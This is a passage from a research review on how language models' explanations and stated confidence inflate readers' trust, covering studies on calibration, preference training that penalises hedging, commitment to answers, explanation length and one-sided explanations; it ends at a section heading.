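*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides independent evidence. Sun, Li and colleagues generated 10,000 yes/no questions by applying logical rules to facts from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, rather than choosing questions by a model's confidence. One rule combines the facts that a person is in Kyoto and that Kyoto is in Japan. They wanted questions that were unlikely to have appeared in models' training data and that models would have to reason about.

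The models' stated confidence far exceeded their accuracy. GPT-4o averaged 94% confidence and answered 63% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o1 averaged 95% confidence and answered 73% correctly. On a subset of 2,000 questions, 545 people working without a model were only slightly overconfident, averaging 70% confidence and 66% accuracy.

In a second experiment, 1,161 people (after exclusions) each answered ten of these questions, rated their confidence in each answer, and could then revise both. Before revising, a control group received no new information, a second group saw the answer of GPT-4o, o1 or Meta's Llama 3.1, and a third group saw the answer and the model's stated confidence. The payment scheme made honest confidence ratings the best strategy. In the table, overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points.

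| What participants saw before revising | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Overconfidence before | Overconfidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| The model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% | 3.7 | 8.7 |
| The answer and its stated confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% | 6.1 | 14.6 |

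Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 points and their overconfidence by 4.2 points, compared with the control group. Seeing both the answer and the model's stated confidence raised them by 7.1 and 7.6 points. Of these further increases, only the one in overconfidence was statistically significant. The models' stated confidence was inflated, so showing it gave people another reason to be overconfident.

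Most of the change came from people whose confidence in their first answer was below the median. The model's answer raised their accuracy by 8.6 points and their overconfidence by 7.0 points. Both measures changed little among people who had started out more confident.

Sun and colleagues also split the results by the model's stated confidence, which was too high but still informative. Answers with a stated confidence above 90% were right more than three-quarters of the time, and the others only about half the time. Participants who saw only the answer did not know how confident the model was. When the model's confidence was above 90%, seeing the answer raised their accuracy by about 10 points and left their overconfidence almost unchanged. When it was between 80% and 90%, their accuracy did not improve and their overconfidence rose by 13 points.

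Because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, these figures also show how much people's confidence changed. It rose by about 10 points whether the model had rated the answer lower or higher, although only the higher-rated answers made people more accurate. This matches the poor discrimination in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, which used different questions and a different way of asking.

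Participants saw only a "Yes" or "No" from the model, so the experiment can't show how much default explanations add to the effect of the answer alone. Participants also rated their confidence in their own final answer, not the model's, so the results do not measure the calibration gap directly. A person who rejected the model's answer and became surer of the opposite would also count as more confident.

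Sun and colleagues use an economic model to show that people can end up worse off even when their answers improve. Greater accuracy helps someone whose payoff depends only on being right. But people often decide how much money or effort to commit based on how likely they think they are to succeed. Someone who is too sure will commit too much, and the loss can outweigh the benefit of a better answer.

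### Newer models

GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini are old models, and no study appears to have directly replicated Experiment 1 with models from 2025 or 2026. More recent studies cover parts of the problem. The puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues used the newer GPT-4.1 and found that participants accepted right and wrong moves about equally often. However, its participants judged short messages about puzzle pieces, not explanations of factual answers.

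*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) compares the wording of models' answers to MMLU questions with the answers' accuracy. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it used strong wording, while Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate however certain they sounded. The wording of these 2024 models' answers would have given readers little help in finding errors.

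*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The researchers told the assistant which answers to argue for, including some wrong ones, and participants learned after each question whether they had been right. The study therefore tests how people respond to persuasion and feedback, not whether they can judge the explanations a model writes for answers it chose itself.

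The average overestimate could well be smaller with current models, because they are right more often. If readers still gave ratings in the mid-seventies, they would underestimate a model that answered 90% of their questions correctly. But greater accuracy would not by itself help readers identify the wrong answers, so the discrimination gap could persist even if the overestimate disappeared.

A full replication would need the model's token probabilities, which many of the newest commercial models do not provide. But researchers could measure readers' calibration and discrimination with any current model, because that requires only the readers' ratings and an answer key.

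## Why the model's confidence does not show in its wording

In the example that opened this report, a model gave option C a probability of 0.46 and then wrote an explanation that left a reader 95% sure that C was correct. Steyvers and colleagues requested explanations with a prompt that contained the question and the model's answer, but not its probability, followed by the instruction "Provide an explanation for the answer you gave." The model processed the whole question again, so it could in principle have found C doubtful a second time, but the prompt included no instruction to do so.

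Steyvers and colleagues offer two hypotheses, neither of which they tested, about why the explanations sound surer than the models are. Training on people's preferences may teach models to write convincing prose, or a model that has committed to an answer may go on to write text that supports it. The wording of the study's own prompt is a simpler possible cause.

### The request for a justification

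Someone who has to justify an answer will normally give the reasons for it and leave out the reasons against it. In later experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 wrote reasons for certainty or for doubt depending on what the prompt requested, even when the question and its chosen answer stayed the same. For example, GPT-3.5 had correctly chosen velocity as the answer to a question about two carts that collide and stick together. When a prompt told it to explain why it was not sure of that answer, it wrote that the carts might not be moving in the same direction, but that they probably were. When the prompt also asked for as few words as possible, it wrote that the carts might have different velocities and wrongly named option D, linear momentum, as the correct answer.

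Models leave out their doubts even when nobody asks them to justify an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 MMLU questions to nine models available in 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. When the prompt contained only the question and its options, 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or uncertainty. This is partly because a multiple-choice question invites a single-letter answer. But asking for step-by-step reasoning, which leaves room for doubts, raised the figure only to 16%. Asking the models to say how certain they were raised it to 65%.

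When the models were asked to express their confidence, their wording partly reflected their accuracy. Answers with a strengthener, such as "I'm certain", were right 53% of the time, and answers with a hedge were right 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The models could therefore express some of their confidence in words, but they rarely did so unless asked. Even when asked, six of the nine models used strengtheners more often than hedges.

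*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and found the same lack of hedging. The researchers had another language model rate how decisively each claim was worded, from 0 to 1, and estimated internal confidence from how often 20 further sampled answers supported the claim. Unless asked to express uncertainty, models often wrote no hedges, and their average decisiveness was close to 1 even when they were very uncertain.

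Models may give only one side when they explain an answer because they were asked to justify it, but that doesn't account for why they seldom hedge when they simply answer a question.

### What preference training rewards

Many developers train their models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses, and the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. They then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Steyvers and colleagues point out that people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations, so a model trained this way may learn to write explanations that are too convincing.

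Zhou and colleagues looked for a bias against uncertainty at each stage of this process. They first compared three models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family: a base model, one trained on example responses, and one trained with RLHF. The first two used more hedges than strengtheners, and the RLHF model did the reverse. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions.

They then examined an open-source reward model from OpenAssistant, using questions about capital cities and replies built from phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners 0.82, and replies with hedges −1.86. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that a person would prefer the higher-scoring response. If this model was trained that way, the difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged replies corresponds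 to predicted odds of about 360 to 1 that a person would prefer the plain reply.

The human raters penalized hedging far less than the reward model did. In four datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have exaggerated this slight preference, but the results may also differ because the replies about capitals varied only in a phrase, while the texts in the datasets varied in many other ways that could have mattered more to raters.

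The datasets also don't show why raters rejected the hedged texts. In the MMLU experiment, hedged answers were wrong more often than answers with strengtheners. If the same was true in these datasets, raters who cared only about correctness would still have rejected more of the hedged texts.

Raters did not reward expressions of certainty, or strengtheners, either. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, strengtheners were slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%) than in the chosen ones (2.72%), and raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with strengtheners. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay, argues that preference data reward fluency and confidence while penalising restraint, but these figures support only the claim that restraint is penalised. Steyvers and Peters also suggest preference training as a reason for the lack of hedges, and they rely on the study by Zhou and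 colleagues.

However, a penalty on hedges would be enough to produce the default explanations. For instance, GPT-3.5's explanation of the cart question gives only the answer and the reasons for it, with no strengthener.

Liu and colleagues provide newer evidence from several models tested before and after different stages of training. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the distance between a claim's decisiveness and the model's internal confidence in it, averaged so that every level of confidence counts equally. A model that always wrote with full decisiveness would score about 0.5, since its score at each level of confidence would equal that confidence. The table gives each model's average score with no request to express uncertainty and with the request that worked best on each dataset. The last column shows whether the model's wording was more decisive on datasets where its confidence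 was higher.

| Model and stage of training | Score, no request | Score, best request | Correlation of decisiveness with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.09 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after training on examples | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
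| Tulu 3 8B, after training on preferences | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.08 |
| Tulu 3 8B, final | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.14 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the scores that further training helps, and the third column suggests that it makes models better at following a request to express uncertainty. The second column is weaker evidence of improvement, because Qwen's increase from 0.45 to 0.51 brings it close to the score it would get by never hedging.

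The correlations favour the preference-training hypothesis. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B worded its answers more decisively on datasets where it was more confident, but the instruction-tuned version did not. Tulu 3 allows a closer test because its developers released versions from successive training stages. The correlation between confidence and decisiveness fell from 0.40 to −0.08 after preference training, then partly recovered in the final stage, which rewards answers that a program can check. In Qwen, the correlation was weak from the start.

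These correlations use averages for whole datasets, so they don't show whether a model hedges on the answers it is less sure of within a dataset. They also come from only three families of small models. Still, they show that the link between confidence and wording weakens at the stage where the hypothesis predicts it will, which a comparison of finished models can't show.

### Commitment to an answer

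A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. Once the text contains "the answer is C", the words likely to follow are mostly in favour of C. Steyvers and colleagues compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to overrate an option after choosing it and to underrate the ones they rejected.

Bayes' rule shows how this could happen without any training on preferences. Let *q* be the question, *a* the answer and *e* a possible explanation. If a model's probabilities were fully consistent with one another, then

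$$P(e\mid q,a)=P(e\mid q)\,\frac{P(a\mid q,e)}{P(a\mid q)}$$

The left side is the probability of writing the explanation after the answer, and *P*(*e* | *q*) is the probability of writing it before any answer. In the opening example, *P*(*a* | *q*) is 0.46. Once the model has written C, reasoning that would raise the probability of C to 0.92 becomes twice as likely, and reasoning that would lower it to 0.23 becomes half as likely. Real models are not fully consistent, so the effect could be larger or smaller, but it favours explanations that make the chosen answer look more probable than it was.

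Some experiments show that a model becomes more confident in an answer after giving it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and made a final choice, sometimes with their first answer visible and sometimes with it hidden. The models showed a choice-supportive bias, which raised their confidence in their first answer and made them keep it even against contrary evidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a similar "ownership bias", in which models rated an answer higher when it appeared to be their own.

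*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the confidence models stated after answering was more closely related to whether they later stood by the answer or abstained than to whether the answer was right. This was also true of reasoning models. Activations recorded immediately after the answer, before the option to abstain appeared, helped predict that decision. These results fit the commitment hypothesis, but they don't show that giving an answer raised the model's confidence, because the model could have been equally sure of a wrong answer before writing it down.

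*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports contrary evidence from asking models for their confidence both before and after answering, with 1,800 samples in each subject area. In nearly all cases, the later ratings were better calibrated and better at predicting which answers were right. The improvements were mostly modest and were largest in mathematics, where working through a problem gives a model information it can't get from the question alone. Committing to an answer may still inflate confidence, but in these tests what the model learned by answering outweighed any such effect.

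These experiments all measured ratings, but the hypothesis is about the wording of explanations. A direct test would have the same model explain its answers, sometimes before naming the answer and sometimes after, and compare how certain the explanations sound. This test would have a weakness, because a model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". It hypothesizes that when researchers push a model's activations towards a wrong answer, the model will state either false premises that support the answer or true premises from which the answer doesn't follow. A reader who knows little about the subject could notice the second kind of error but would probably miss the first.

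This problem may be worst when the model is unsure, which is when users most need a warning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that when a model's initial belief was weak, its written reasoning was more likely to misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

Commitment is unlikely to be the main cause of the missing hedges. Base models also write one token at a time, so if commitment were enough, they should sound as certain as the finished models. But the base models that Zhou and colleagues tested used more hedges than strengtheners, and the wording of the base Llama model followed its confidence across datasets. Commitment could still affect the content of an explanation by making a model give reasons for C and omit the case for A, while preference training removed phrases such as "I'm not sure".

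### Hedges in newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released between 2022 and 2024. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. The prompt told the models to use a hedge when uncertain. A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but still use it consistently, so the researchers calculated each model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it used a given expression. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

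The averages for different expressions were close together. Their standard deviation was 16% of their mean for GPT-5 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the mean was 0.80, for example, the averages would typically differ from it by about 0.13 for GPT-5 and 0.06 for Gemini. Liu and Cohan say a narrow range of confidence does not explain this, since the models' confidence generally ran from 0 to 1 within a task. But a few very low values can produce a wide range, so the averages could still be close together partly because the models were confident most of the time.

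The meaning of an expression also changed between tasks. GPT-5's average confidence when using each expression predicted its confidence in new sentences with an error of 0.11 on the same dataset and 0.26 on a different one. Models ranked the expressions fairly consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. Among hedged sentences alone, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. For most models, then, the choice of hedge indicates little about confidence beyond what the presence of a hedge already indicates.

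Reasoning models can show the opposite mismatch. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level science questions, this training lowered the average decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.80 to 0.46, but two measures of its internal confidence rose, from 0.84 to 0.89 and from 0.74 to 0.79. The decisiveness of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while one measure of its confidence rose slightly and the other fell from 0.91 to 0.82. Both models had learned to write more hesitation and self-correction, but their confidence had not dropped by as much.

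This training had the models imitate text, with no comparisons between preferred and rejected responses. It suggests a broader version of the preference-training hypothesis, in which models learn how certain to sound as part of their style, and training can make them sound more or less certain without much changing their internal confidence.

How badly a trace misrepresents the model's confidence depends on how researchers measure that confidence. In the same study, the decisiveness of whole traces correlated at 0.63 with a measure based on token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with one based on repeated sampling. The first correlation may be higher partly because both the decisiveness rating and the token probabilities depend on the trace's wording.

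Some of the misplaced certainty in these traces arises because the model's internal confidence is itself too high. An 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 63% of a set of olympiad mathematics problems and 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Its average decisiveness fell only from 0.83 to 0.68, and its internal confidence on the harder set was still between 0.65 and 0.73, depending on the measure. GPT-4.1's internal confidence also stayed high in the puzzle study.

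## What longer explanations do to readers' confidence

The length of an explanation, as well as its wording, affects how much readers believe it. In Experiment 2, Steyvers and colleagues had each model explain its answers at three lengths and with three degrees of certainty ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure"), for nine versions of each explanation. Each participant saw one version per question, and the researchers rotated the versions so that all nine appeared about equally often for every question.

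The prompt set no length limit for the long explanations and requested as few words as possible for the short ones. The shortest version, here called hedge-only, contained the opening phrase and the answer but no reasons, for example "I am not sure that the answer is [A]."

| Model and questions | Long (median words) | Short (median words) | Hedge-only (median words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 | 34 | 9 |
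| PaLM2, multiple choice | 64 | 24 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 95 | 24 | 9 |

Readers thought answers with long explanations were more likely to be right than answers with short ones (a Bayes factor of 25), and answers with short explanations were more likely to be right than answers with only a hedge (a Bayes factor above 100). Both results combine the data from all three models. The models chose their answers before writing any explanation, so the answers were equally accurate at every explanation length.

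### What the Bayes factors mean

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis is that length makes a difference to readers' ratings, and the other is that it makes none:

$$\mathrm{BF}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{difference})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{no difference})}$$

A Bayes factor of 25 means that the ratings are 25 times as probable if long and short explanations differ in their effect than if they don't. Someone who initially thought both hypotheses equally likely should now favour a difference by 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%. A sceptic who started at 10 to 1 against a difference should now favour one by 2.5 to 1. Steyvers and colleagues count a factor above 10 as strong evidence and one between 3 and 10 as moderate.

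The experiment's second question was whether longer explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for hedge-only answers. The Bayes factor was 0.23, and values below 1 favour the hypothesis of no difference. The data were therefore about 4.3 times as probable if the two AUCs are the same as if they differ, which counts as moderate evidence. Starting from even odds, the probability of no difference is about 81%.

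A Bayes factor measures the strength of the evidence for an effect, not the size of the effect. With enough ratings, a difference of two or three percentage points could produce a factor of 25. The paper establishes that length matters, but it shows readers' average ratings at each length only in a chart and doesn't state how many points length adds.

### What readers learned from the extra text

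Readers of a hedge-only answer saw the question, the answer and an opening phrase unrelated to whether the answer was right. They still reached an AUC of 0.57, so they must have drawn on their own knowledge or on how plausible the answer looked. Adding up to a hundred words of reasoning did not raise the AUC.

However, the experiment was not well suited to detecting an improvement. The opening phrases strongly affected the ratings, and the researchers rotated them across questions regardless of whether the answers were correct. The phrases therefore added noise at every length, which probably also explains why both AUCs were lower than the 0.59 to 0.60 for default explanations in Experiment 1. Each participant also saw only about 13 answers at each length, too few for a precise individual AUC. The noise could have hidden a small benefit from longer explanations. Comparing only explanations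 with the same opening phrase would remove much of this noise.

The longer texts sometimes contained better reasons. For the question about two carts that collide and stick together, GPT-3.5's short "I am sure" explanation contained the false claim that velocity "is conserved in collisions". The long version correctly named momentum as the conserved quantity and added that the carts' different masses rule out equal kinetic energy or equal momentum. A reader who knew some physics would have good reason to prefer the long version, even though both gave the same correct answer. But a model can also write a detailed argument for a wrong answer, and a reader who can't check the physics has no way to tell such an argument from a correct one.

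### When extra length makes calibration worse

Steyvers and colleagues report readers' confidence and AUC by explanation length, but not readers' calibration error. The effect of a longer explanation on the calibration gap depends on whether readers already have too much or too little confidence in the answers.

Suppose readers rate every answer at 0.70 after a short explanation and at 0.75 after a long one. If 60% of the answers are right, the longer explanation raises the readers' expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.10 to 0.15. If 85% are right, it lowers their ECE from 0.15 to 0.10. The explanation's length doesn't affect the model's own ECE, so the calibration gap changes by the same amount as the readers' ECE. The readers' AUC stays at 0.5 because they give right and wrong answers the same rating.

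In Experiment 1, readers clearly overestimated the accuracy of the multiple-choice answers, so explanations that raised their confidence further would have made calibration worse. GPT-4o mini answers ordinary trivia more accurately than the questions selected for the experiment. On ordinary trivia, a longer explanation could bring readers' average confidence closer to the model's accuracy without helping them find the errors.

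Shortening explanations is therefore a crude remedy for overconfidence, and it would do harm wherever readers already trust a model too little.

### Length as a shortcut for quality

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read the explanations superficially and took length as a sign of quality. The idea comes from research on persuasion, in which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo distinguish between thinking a message through (the central route) and relying on superficial cues (the peripheral route). Steyvers and colleagues cite the pair's 1984 paper on the quantity and quality of arguments among work suggesting that longer explanations can seem more credible even when they add no meaningful information. They also cite peer-review experiments by Goldberg and colleagues (2023), in which readers found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive and informative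 than shorter ones with the same information.

This account fits the participants in Experiment 2, most of whom knew too little about the subjects to judge the arguments. But the results would look the same if they had read every word carefully. Each added reason for an answer gives an attentive reader some more ground to believe it. If the model's reasons for its wrong answers seem as good as those for its right ones, careful lay readers will also become more confident without getting any better at telling which answers are right.

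Separating the two explanations would require an experiment that lengthens the text without adding reasons, as in the research on peer reviews. Experiment 2 changed both the length and the number of reasons. The short version added a reason that the hedge-only version lacked, and the long version usually added several more.

The length of a text can be a poor guide to how many claims it makes, as *Just the Facts* (2026) illustrates. In this study, an AI model tried to talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. When prompted to be as short as possible while still being persuasive, the model wrote 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226, a reduction of 52%, but the number of claims fell by only about a third, from 26.2 to 17.7. A reader who responded to the number of claims would therefore have noticed less of a change than one who responded to the number of words. When another prompt told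 the model to avoid facts, it wrote 829 words with only about seven claims.

Longer explanations can also fail to improve understanding. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's response was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn, and about 10% higher odds of renewed confusion. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even between responses of equal length. The study did not experimentally vary response length, so the tutor may have written more to students who were already struggling. Still, the association does not support the idea that readers trust longer explanations because they have understood more.

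### Medium-length texts and planted errors

Two experiments from 2026 did not find that people simply believe longer texts more. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 24 participants, mostly professionals in the United States and Britain, 15 questions from a standard test of critical thinking. One question was whether a statement about free speech depends on a particular assumption about history. OpenAI's GPT-5 had written a step-by-step analysis and a yes/no conclusion for each question, and participants judged whether the response was correct. In seven of the 15 responses, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the reasoning unchanged.

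The responses ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. According to their statistical model, participants rejected 25% of the short wrong responses, 54% of the medium-length ones and 31% of the long ones. The table shows the share of wrong responses that participants accepted next to the share of right responses they accepted. Because each judgement was yes or no, the AUC can be calculated from these figures as the average of the share of right responses accepted and the share of wrong responses rejected.

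| Length of response | Right responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 0.55 |

By these figures, participants could not tell correct short responses from incorrect ones, and they did best with medium-length responses. Friedman and colleagues suggest that medium-length text may be a "sweet spot", with enough structure to engage readers but not so much that it overwhelms them.

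The data are too limited to support this. Seven wrong responses in three length groups average just over two per group, so the high figure for medium length rests on very few questions. The lengths also came from GPT-5 rather than random assignment, and it may have written more about questions that needed more analysis. If the planted errors in the medium group were easier to spot, the results would look the same. The 95% confidence intervals are also wide, at 13% to 42% for short wrong responses, 36% to 71% for medium ones and 17% to 49% for long ones. They may even be too narrow, because the statistical model allowed for differences between questions but apparently not between participants.

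The task also differed from the one in Experiment 2 because the researchers created wrong responses by changing only the conclusion. The analysis still supported the right answer, so a careful reader could find the error without knowing the subject. One participant noticed that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". A default explanation normally supports the answer the model has chosen, so a wrong one seldom contains such a contradiction. Even the shortest response in this experiment, at 42 words, was longer than the typical short explanation in Experiment 2, so the experiment included nothing comparable to the shorter texts that readers in Experiment 2 believed less.

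Friedman and colleagues recommend a follow-up that presents the same information in responses of about 50, 100 and 150 words. If every question appeared at all three lengths, as in Experiment 2, differences between questions would no longer distort the comparison.

### Length and persuasion

The second experiment, from *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), measured persuasion instead of perceived confidence. Its 407 participants in Britain read about a fictional city's plan for flood barriers and the budget experts recommended to cover the plan's risks. They then talked to an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Participants rated their confidence in the experts' evaluation from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers measured persuasion as the drop in this rating.

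The assistant used the same counterarguments with everyone. For about half of the participants, it related the arguments to the person's work, studies or hobbies, which lengthened its answers from about 98 words to about 119. It also used either a neutral tone or a warm one, with praise and emojis. With a neutral tone, the longer answers were less persuasive, lowering people's confidence in the experts by 4.4 points, compared with 11.5 points for the shorter answers. With a warm tone, confidence fell by 8.2 points after the longer answers and 4.0 points after the shorter ones, but this difference was not statistically significant.

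Yazan and colleagues found that answer length did not predict persuasion when they added it to their statistical model (standardised effect −0.064, p = 0.38). Length was also unrelated to persuasion among participants who used the same version of the assistant.

This null result has little bearing on Experiment 2, because the answers hardly varied in length. The longer answers had only about a fifth more words than the shorter ones, whereas the long explanations in Experiment 2 were roughly three to four times as long as the short ones. Within each version of the assistant, the standard deviation of answer length was only five to nine words, so an effect of length would have been hard to detect. A p-value of 0.38 means only that the data are compatible with no effect. Unlike a Bayes factor below 1, it is not evidence that length has no effect. The scenario also had no correct answer, so the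 experiment can't show whether persuasion made people's judgements better or worse.

The experiment is more informative about the kind of text that adds length. The extra words were mostly analogies and references to the participant's background, which were irrelevant to the budget. Yazan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this material may have diluted the arguments, since irrelevant information is known to weaken the effect of relevant information. If they are right, length alone doesn't persuade readers, and the extra text in Experiment 2 may have raised confidence because it consisted of reasons for the answer.

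In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, the AI adviser's messages were about four times as long as those of human advisers, and participants rated the AI as more persuasive. The two kinds of adviser differed in many other ways, so length may have had nothing to do with the higher rating. The number of messages in a conversation had no detectable relation to whether the adviser succeeded.

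### Whether longer answers are right more often

It would be reasonable to trust longer answers more if they were right more often. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they were, using 169 multiple-choice radiology questions and 34 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models answered each question twice, once unaided and once with a report of relevant material that an automated system had retrieved from a radiology reference source.

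Without the retrieved material, the models wrote a median of 280 tokens when they were right and 256 when they were wrong. With it, the medians were 660 and 668. The researchers describe these differences with Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer is longer than a randomly chosen wrong one, minus the probability that it is shorter. Delta was 0.04 without the retrieved material and −0.004 with it. These values correspond to AUCs of 0.52 and 0.50, so a reader who judged the answers by length alone would have done little or no better than by guessing. The difference without the retrieved material was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but with over 5,700 answers in each condition, even a negligible difference can be significant.

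The figures pool all 34 models, whose unaided accuracy ranged from 37% to 88%. Pooling could hide a relation between length and correctness within a single model. If the more accurate models tended to write more, but each model also wrote more when a question was hard for it and it answered wrongly, these tendencies would partly cancel in the pooled data. Someone who always uses the same assistant needs to know how length relates to correctness in that assistant's answers, where unusual length could even be a sign of error.

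With the retrieved material, answers were more than twice as long, and the average share of models that answered a question correctly rose from 74% to 81%. The models presumably did better because they had relevant evidence, and the longer answers were a by-product. A person comparing two systems might therefore be right to prefer the one that writes more, yet be unable to tell from its length whether a particular answer is correct.

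All these questions had a single correct option, but when readers need the whole text to be true, a longer one gives the model more opportunities to make a mistake. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) tested this with 50 questions that a model answered from supplied documents. The model was told to answer in one short sentence, told to answer in detail with supporting facts, or given no guidance on length. An automated judge scored how faithful each answer was to the documents. One-sentence answers scored 0.179 higher on average than detailed ones, but detailed answers scored higher after the researchers adjusted statistically for length. They conclude that the short answers did better only because they contained fewer claims for the judge to reject, and that the detailed answers had more supported claims for their length.

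The adjustment is hard to interpret because the prompts differed only in the length they requested, and few detailed answers could have been as short as the one-sentence ones. The scores also measure agreement with the documents, which might be wrong. But the unadjusted comparison is the relevant one for readers who rely on everything in an answer. They have reason to check a detailed answer more carefully than a brief one, even though the extra detail may make it more convincing.

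## What visible reasoning and arguments do to readers' judgement

By default, a model's explanation supports its answer, whether or not the answer is right. In several experiments, researchers have changed the argument in a text, or how sound that argument is, and recorded whether readers accept the answer.

### Explanations and source passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people each judge whether 20 claims were true. Half of each person's claims were false, and all came from a collection whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers. One group saw only the claims. The other groups also saw ten paragraphs that a search system had found in Wikipedia, an explanation by ChatGPT (then GPT-3.5), both of these, or two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. ChatGPT had the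 same ten paragraphs when it wrote its explanations. Its single explanations gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims.

Readers of the one-sided explanations judged 74% of claims correctly, compared with 73% for readers of the paragraphs and 59% for people who saw only the claims. They took about one minute per claim, while readers of the paragraphs took two and a half. But these averages combine two very different results.

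| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

Readers accepted wrong verdicts 65% of the time (an accuracy of 35%) and right verdicts 87% of the time. Together, these rates correspond to an AUC of 0.61, close to the 0.59 to 0.60 that Steyvers and colleagues found for default explanations. Readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. When they gave their reasons, many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially if it quoted the paragraphs, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

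Adding the paragraphs to the explanation did not reliably improve accuracy when the explanation was wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 43% with the paragraphs and 35% without them, a difference that could be due to chance with only 16 people in each group. Participants who saw both took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, confirmed the main result in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model. The researchers varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included clickable sources. Explanations increased reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, and reduced reliance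 on wrong ones.

Both features made participants more confident in their own final answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. Sources can help only if people open them and find something relevant. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Participants looked for sources to verify details, and those who found helpful information there relied less on wrong answers. The researchers also cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on source links.

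### Arguments for and against an answer

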